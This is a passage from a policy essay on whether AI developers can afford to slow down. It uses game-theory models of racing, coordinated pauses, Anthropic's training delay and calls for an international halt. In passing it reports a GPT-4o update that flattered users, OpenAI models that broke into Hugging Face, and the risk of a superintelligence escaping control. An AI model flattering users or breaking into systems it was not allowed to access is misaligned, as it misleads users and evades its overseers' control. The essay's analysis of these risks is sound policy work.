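The same essay treats technical risks very differently. It proposes compulsory testing by outsiders for four risks, which are cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and would let the government block a model only because of those risks. The government could not block a model for putting ten million people out of work, even if the evidence were convincing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces the company's formal proposals, makes a similar division, with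 one framework to give governments power over dangerous models and another to prepare workers and share out the gains.

There is a reasonable argument for this division. Job losses depend on employers and governments as well as on the model, and a government can compensate people who lose their jobs but not people who die in an epidemic. A power to block any model that threatened jobs would also let established industries stop almost any competitor.

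On the other hand, compensation helps only if people receive it. Amodei begins his essay by complaining that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI changes completely. He also cites the control dilemma to explain why his company at first asked only for transparency, when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. The dilemma is worse for employment, because firms that have reorganised around AI will be hard to change back. If politicians are as slow as he says, a plan that depends on them may leave many people without either a job or the promised support.

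The technical frameworks address some social concerns. Anthropic set its threshold for automated research partly because rapid progress could upset the global balance of power. It recommends that developers across the industry who reach that threshold restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with such models. This is a precaution against people seizing power with a model that works as intended. The EU code also asks companies to consider risks to economic security and democratic processes, although its four compulsory subjects are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

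### Social study lags behind

In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society in 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The consensus they published in July says that almost all developers test what their models can do, though some do so much more rigorously than others. It calls the study of AI's effects on society an emerging science that receives far too little attention in current research. The participants thought the subject was inherently difficult because the effects are spread out and depend on institutions as well as models.

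They didn't consider the technical side mature either. Tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but failing to find a danger doesn't rule it out. Even so, a tester can isolate a model in a closed network and have a result within a day, whereas nobody can isolate a labour market to test how it would respond.

Researchers can come closer to studying consequences in advance than they usually do. The Singapore participants recommended field trials that start with a few people and expand, as drug trials do, and that pay attention to effects on mental health. Monitoring what users say can also give early warning. Dai and colleagues (2026) found that discussions of emotional dependence on ChatGPT had risen sharply in an online forum nearly six months before journalists reported the problem. Both methods need a working product, so they can help more with the next release than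 with the first.

Concerns about social effects have led developers to stagger the release of some AI products or withdraw them, but in these three cases the product already existed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it was worried about misuse. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew features meant to infer people's emotions from their faces, citing privacy and the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and could encourage harmful behaviour. Its tests had not identified the problem before release.

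No frontier developer is publicly known to have cancelled or redesigned a training run because a study predicted unemployment, concentrated power or some other social harm. When Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, it gave security and alignment as its reasons. Companies may have made such decisions privately, and a social study could have found that a model was worth building. But while OpenAI's framework describes a Critical ability to attack computers that would require a halt, none of the frameworks describes a social finding that would. Until one does, a team that predicts mass unemployment can warn the government and publish its figures, but the company can still start the training run on schedule.

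## Whether waiting works when rivals do not wait

A company that called off a training run because of a study would have to watch its competitors carry on with theirs. Anthropic cited less careful rivals when it withdrew its promise to pause alone. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Other people can build the same thing.
2. They will not wait.
3. Whoever builds it first shapes what happens afterwards.
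4. So a careful builder who waits makes matters worse.

Careless builders can use this argument too. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race to superintelligence because he believes it would happen without him. If all the competitors reason this way, they may all be racing even though none of them wants to.

### Can somebody else build it?

Another developer can usually match a frontier AI model within months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere,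 the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

A leader can still wait, but these figures limit how long. A company that is four months ahead can spend three of them on study and still be first. Its rivals learn from it, so they may also slow down when it does. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field.

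For mirror bacteria the first premise is false for now, since nobody can make them.

### A game for two developers

The second premise, that rivals won't wait, depends on what they gain by rushing. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to study a system before building it. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B studies first | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A studies first | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
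| A rushes | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B studies, A gets 8 by studying and 10 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets nothing by studying and 3 by rushing. A does better by rushing in either case, and so does B. So both rush and get 3 each, though each would have gotten 8 if both had studied. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied that name to the American AI companies' situation.

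*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the argument as a formula for two rival economies. Each one's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so whichever pauses alone becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out any accident that would ruin both, and it is unsurprising that rivals race if we assume they care only about being ahead.

Now suppose both developers come to believe that an unstudied system is dangerous, with, say, a 40% chance of failure. If rushing alone yields 10 when the system works and nothing when it fails, it is worth only 6 on average. Each developer now does best by doing what the other does. If B studies, A now prefers to study too, because studying is worth 8 and rushing only 6. If B rushes, A still prefers to rush, because rushing is worth 3 and studying is worth nothing.

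Rushing alone is worth less than 8 whenever the chance of failure is above 20%, so the chance doesn't have to be as high as 40%. If the developer would also lose 90 in a failure, any chance above 2% is enough.

A's choice now depends on trust. If A thinks B will study with probability q, A should study when

8q > 6q + 3(1 − q),

which means when q is above 60%. In the original game, A would have rushed even if it had been certain that B would wait.

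If the danger is greater still, A might not need to trust B at all. If each developer gets −5 when both rush, A should wait even when B rushes, because waiting gives A 0. This holds only if A's rushing adds to the danger, which it doesn't if B's system alone is enough to ruin everybody.

More elaborate models give similar results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even research that advances almost as fast as capabilities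 can't always prevent a race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. As the states expect more harm from losing control of a superintelligence, they can move from racing to a situation where each would pause if it trusted the other, and then to one where both pause even without that trust. States that are nearly level are the most tempted to race. The leader may also pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to keep going. Two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, so they had some reason to hope for this result.

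### Shared findings and verification

Waiting works only if both developers believe in the danger. If B still thinks that rushing alone is worth 10, B will rush, and A can only choose between payoffs of 3 and 0. A developer that keeps evidence of the danger secret may therefore have to go on racing against rivals who don't know about it.

In 2023 *Coordinated Pausing* proposed a way for developers to act on such discoveries together. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers hear about it and pause related work too. They all resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. A rival might suspect a trick, so it needs enough detail to repeat the test. Sharing that detail can be difficult when it would also help somebody misuse the model.

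Even developers who agree about the danger need to know whether the others are keeping their word. Suppose A and B play the original game every month, in a race they expect to last about ten months, and each threatens to rush for good once it catches the other cheating. Steady study earns 80 over ten months. If A cheats from the start and B finds out after one month, A earns 10 + 9 × 3 = 37. If B takes eight months to find out, A earns 80 + 2 × 3 = 86, and cheating pays. (The threat also fails if both know exactly which month will be the last, because neither has anything left to lose then.)

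Fudenberg and Koh find the same effect when firms can hide their progress until they release a product. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build by cheating before anyone responds. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so checks at release come too late to enforce an agreement to slow down.

Small decisions can also add up to a race. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice earns more points in every round, but the risk of disaster accumulates. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both therefore do better by being safe once the total risk exceeds about 13%, even though neither has a reason to be cautious in any single round.

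### When knowing more makes a race worse

An older model seems to favour secrecy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

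If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is then

1 − μ/(en),

or zero if that is negative. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. The model then gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
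|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The danger increases with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also increases when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model already know exactly how much risk they take and learn only who is ahead, so this result is not a reason to hide evidence that a system is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about capabilities because their firms can watch each other and respond, while Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once. Publishing the leader's position may therefore be dangerous during a final sprint but useful under an enforceable agreement.

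### Does the first builder decide what happens?

The third premise is true only if the first builder can control what it has built. If a superintelligence escapes control, it hardly matters which company built it, so a builder who rushes to be first may lose the influence that was supposed to justify rushing. In a November memo quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

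Amodei also thinks a leading company can influence its rivals. He calls this a "race to the top", which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, but the mechanism is plausible. He says a company that isn't in front can also influence others this way, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for racing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race towards superintelligence at the same time as a race towards better practices.

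A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example of how the conclusion might follow. If things would go well 80% of the time when Anthropic moves quickly and 60% of the time when somebody else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. But suppose Anthropic could raise its own figure to 90% by waiting for a while. If k is its chance of staying ahead, waiting is better when

0.9k + 0.6(1 − k) > 0.8,

which means when k is above two-thirds. A careful builder with a safe lead should then use some of it for study, while one that would probably lose the lead should not. The calculation leaves out the cost of delay to people the technology might help. It also relies on Anthropic's judgement that it is the more careful builder, and its rivals may think the same of themselves.

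### What happened in 2026

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a public letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later listed 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

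John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. In the game, such knowledge could make each developer think the other is more likely to wait. But signing takes little effort, so the signatures are weak evidence of what companies would do.

In September Amodei himself called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He also thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, pausing to study AI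 became worthwhile at about the time it became hardest for developers to leave the race.

In September Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic countries coordinate limits on progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had given a slowdown "zero chance" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, and had said that Musk would never slow down. But Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the direction of Amodei's proposal, and on 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

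Amodei's November essay turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Besides risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, he proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The government would also be able to block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

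Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would do. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

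| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait | Fully automated AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | Fully automated AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

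The pretraining delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting periods do more because they apply to each new AI model, but researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. All these figures are uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is a little too low. Even so, none of the measures comes close to the year or two that Amodei wanted. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

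The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only how long the pause postpones dangerous capabilities, not what Anthropic can learn in six weeks. If its engineers use the time to make the model harder to steal, the training run will be safer even if later models arrive almost on schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause simply fell at a convenient point between training runs, and outsiders can't easily tell.

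Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A single day's trading is weak evidence, but it fits poorly with the claim that no company can afford to wait. OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks and shelved a finished model. So the claim that rivals will not wait was too strong, at least for waits of a few weeks. We can infer little from these events about longer waits, or about whether Chinese developers would join in.

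### Who should set the pace?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Sacks argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while firms making many small custom models cannot. This is a good reason to keep the rules narrow. The waiting period, at least, would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would not affect most small firms. A newcomer that reached the frontier would still find it harder than Anthropic does to pay for audits.

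In September, Sacks had also said that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Leaving safety to each developer works if unsafe systems mainly hurt their makers, but it works badly in the first game, where each developer gains by rushing.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but opposes letting AI companies regulate themselves. He notes that Amodei's concern did not stop Anthropic from preparing to sell shares to the public, and that banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments require it. Evaluators who depend on Anthropic's permission, and who could earn far more by joining its staff, might not challenge it for long. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause supports Karpf's distrust.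 Amodei's November proposal partly answers his objection, since Amodei asked for compulsory evaluators and wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure universal compliance. The proposal doesn't settle how much influence the companies should have over the law.

Private coordination may also be illegal. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged frontier developers to work together on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Later that month, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had already written that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

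The subscribers' general concern is reasonable, because competitors who agree to hold back better products can harm their customers, and they could easily use safety as an excuse. A public authority could avoid much of this problem by setting the same waiting period for everyone and publishing its reasons.

### The case for an international halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think slowing a few American companies is not enough. They propose a halt, led by the United States and China, that would come in stages and eventually cover every country. Because the two governments distrust each other, each could make its own checks instead of relying only on the inspectors who track AI chips.

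They acknowledge that the halt would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. They also admit that the political will does not yet exist. Delaying the halt could make it harder to enforce, since chips may spread and developers may learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

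Lifland would pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan would risk only part of the American lead to find out whether rivals will wait. *How to pace the US frontier*, another post from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good.

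Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Even Amodei's extra year or two is longer than that lead, which he puts at 6 to 12 months. On his figures, gaining the extra time seems to require either Chinese cooperation or some way of slowing Chinese developers. Amodei favours tighter controls on chip exports, which might slow those developers but could also make cooperation harder to get.

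### Changing the order of inventions

A builder who waits can work on defences in the meantime. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, in which societies try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Suppose a dangerous technology is five years away and the defence against it is seven years away, leaving people unprotected for two years. If societies delay the danger by one year and bring the defence forward by 18 months, the defence arrives six months before the danger.

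The protective half of this plan doesn't require rivals to agree, because one company can develop better ways to detect break-ins and give them to everyone. In the two-developer game, good defences raise the payoff for waiting while the other developer rushes. If that payoff rises from 0 to 4 and rushing alone is worth 6, A should wait whatever B does, so it no longer needs to trust B. If rushing alone is still worth 10, defences are not enough, because A would rather rush whenever it expects B to wait.

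It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so cryptographers have time to respond, but the discovery could also help somebody design a better attack. Methods that make an AI model follow instructions more reliably also make it easier to sell, which may bring more money into the race.

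Tools for checking what a data centre is training are a clearer case, because they make cheating harder to hide without making anybody's model more capable. Researchers can develop them before governments agree to a halt, and governments that distrust each other are unlikely to agree to a halt without them.
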